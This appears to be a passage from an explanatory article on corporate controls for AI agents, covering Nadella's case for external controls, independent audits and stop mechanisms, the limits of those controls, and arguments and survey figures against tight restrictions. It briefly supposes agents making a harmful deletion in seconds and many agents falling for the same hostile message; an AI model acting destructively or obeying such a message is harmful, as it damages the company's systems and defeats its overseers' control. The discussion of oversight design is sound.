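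Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular code, but Nadella pointed out that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to its training data or its weights, the numbers that training produces. A supplier's assurances therefore don't relieve the company using the model of responsibility. He wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to be outside the model, and audits that don't depend on the model under review. In his view, no model should check its own work, and no important outcome should depend on a single model. He also wants tamper-proof records that people can read, constant testing of whole systems, and prompt disclosure of failures to those affected. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

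Controls outside the model apply whatever the model does, but the software that enforces them can fail, as Microsoft's rule for confidential mail did in early 2026. An emergency shutoff that a person has to trigger may also be too late, because a harmful deletion can take seconds.

Two differences between agents and employees are reasons to give an agent less access than a trusted employee in the same job. Companies restrain insiders partly through the threat of dismissal or prosecution, which they can't use on a model. A thousand agents running the same model may also all fall for the same message, whereas one engineer's bad judgement does not spread to every other engineer. Nadella has a commercial interest in his conclusion, because Microsoft sells many of the controls he recommends.

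### The case against tight limits

Critics of strict controls argue that an agent is useful because it can work across whatever systems a job requires. If it has to get new permission for each one, they say, an employee might as well do the work. Eight in ten agent users in Clutch's survey reported faster turnaround, and 58% reported higher output. These results are self-reported, but they explain why people want the tools and why a policy of "low-risk tasks only" will meet resistance.

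If the official tool is too restricted, employees may turn to unapproved ones, which the company can't see or limit. NIST makes a version of this argument about consumers, saying that they will go on sharing passwords unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path". Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) likewise advises companies to give staff approved places to experiment. This is plausible, but none of the surveys compares strict companies with lenient ones, so they don't show how many employees turn to unapproved tools because of tight limits. Clutch's figure on employer encouragement suggests that many would build agents anyway.

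JumpCloud argues that good controls speed up adoption, because companies hesitate to expand their use of agents when they can't tell what those agents can access. It cites a finding that 92% of organisations hit limits when they try to scale up AI. The finding doesn't show that poor access control caused those limits, and cost or unreliable results could explain many of them.

The staff time required also depends on which limit a company chooses. Igor Epshteyn, chief executive of the software company Coherent Solutions, says in Clutch's report that rules don't have to be perfect before employees can experiment. He suggests letting an agent draft emails or Slack replies without permission to send them, which still saves much of the time. This works well for a manager with ten replies a day, who would spend two and a half minutes checking them at 15 seconds each. A support desk with 2,000 replies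 a day would need more than eight hours of checking, so it would have to pay someone to check replies full-time or send some of them unread.
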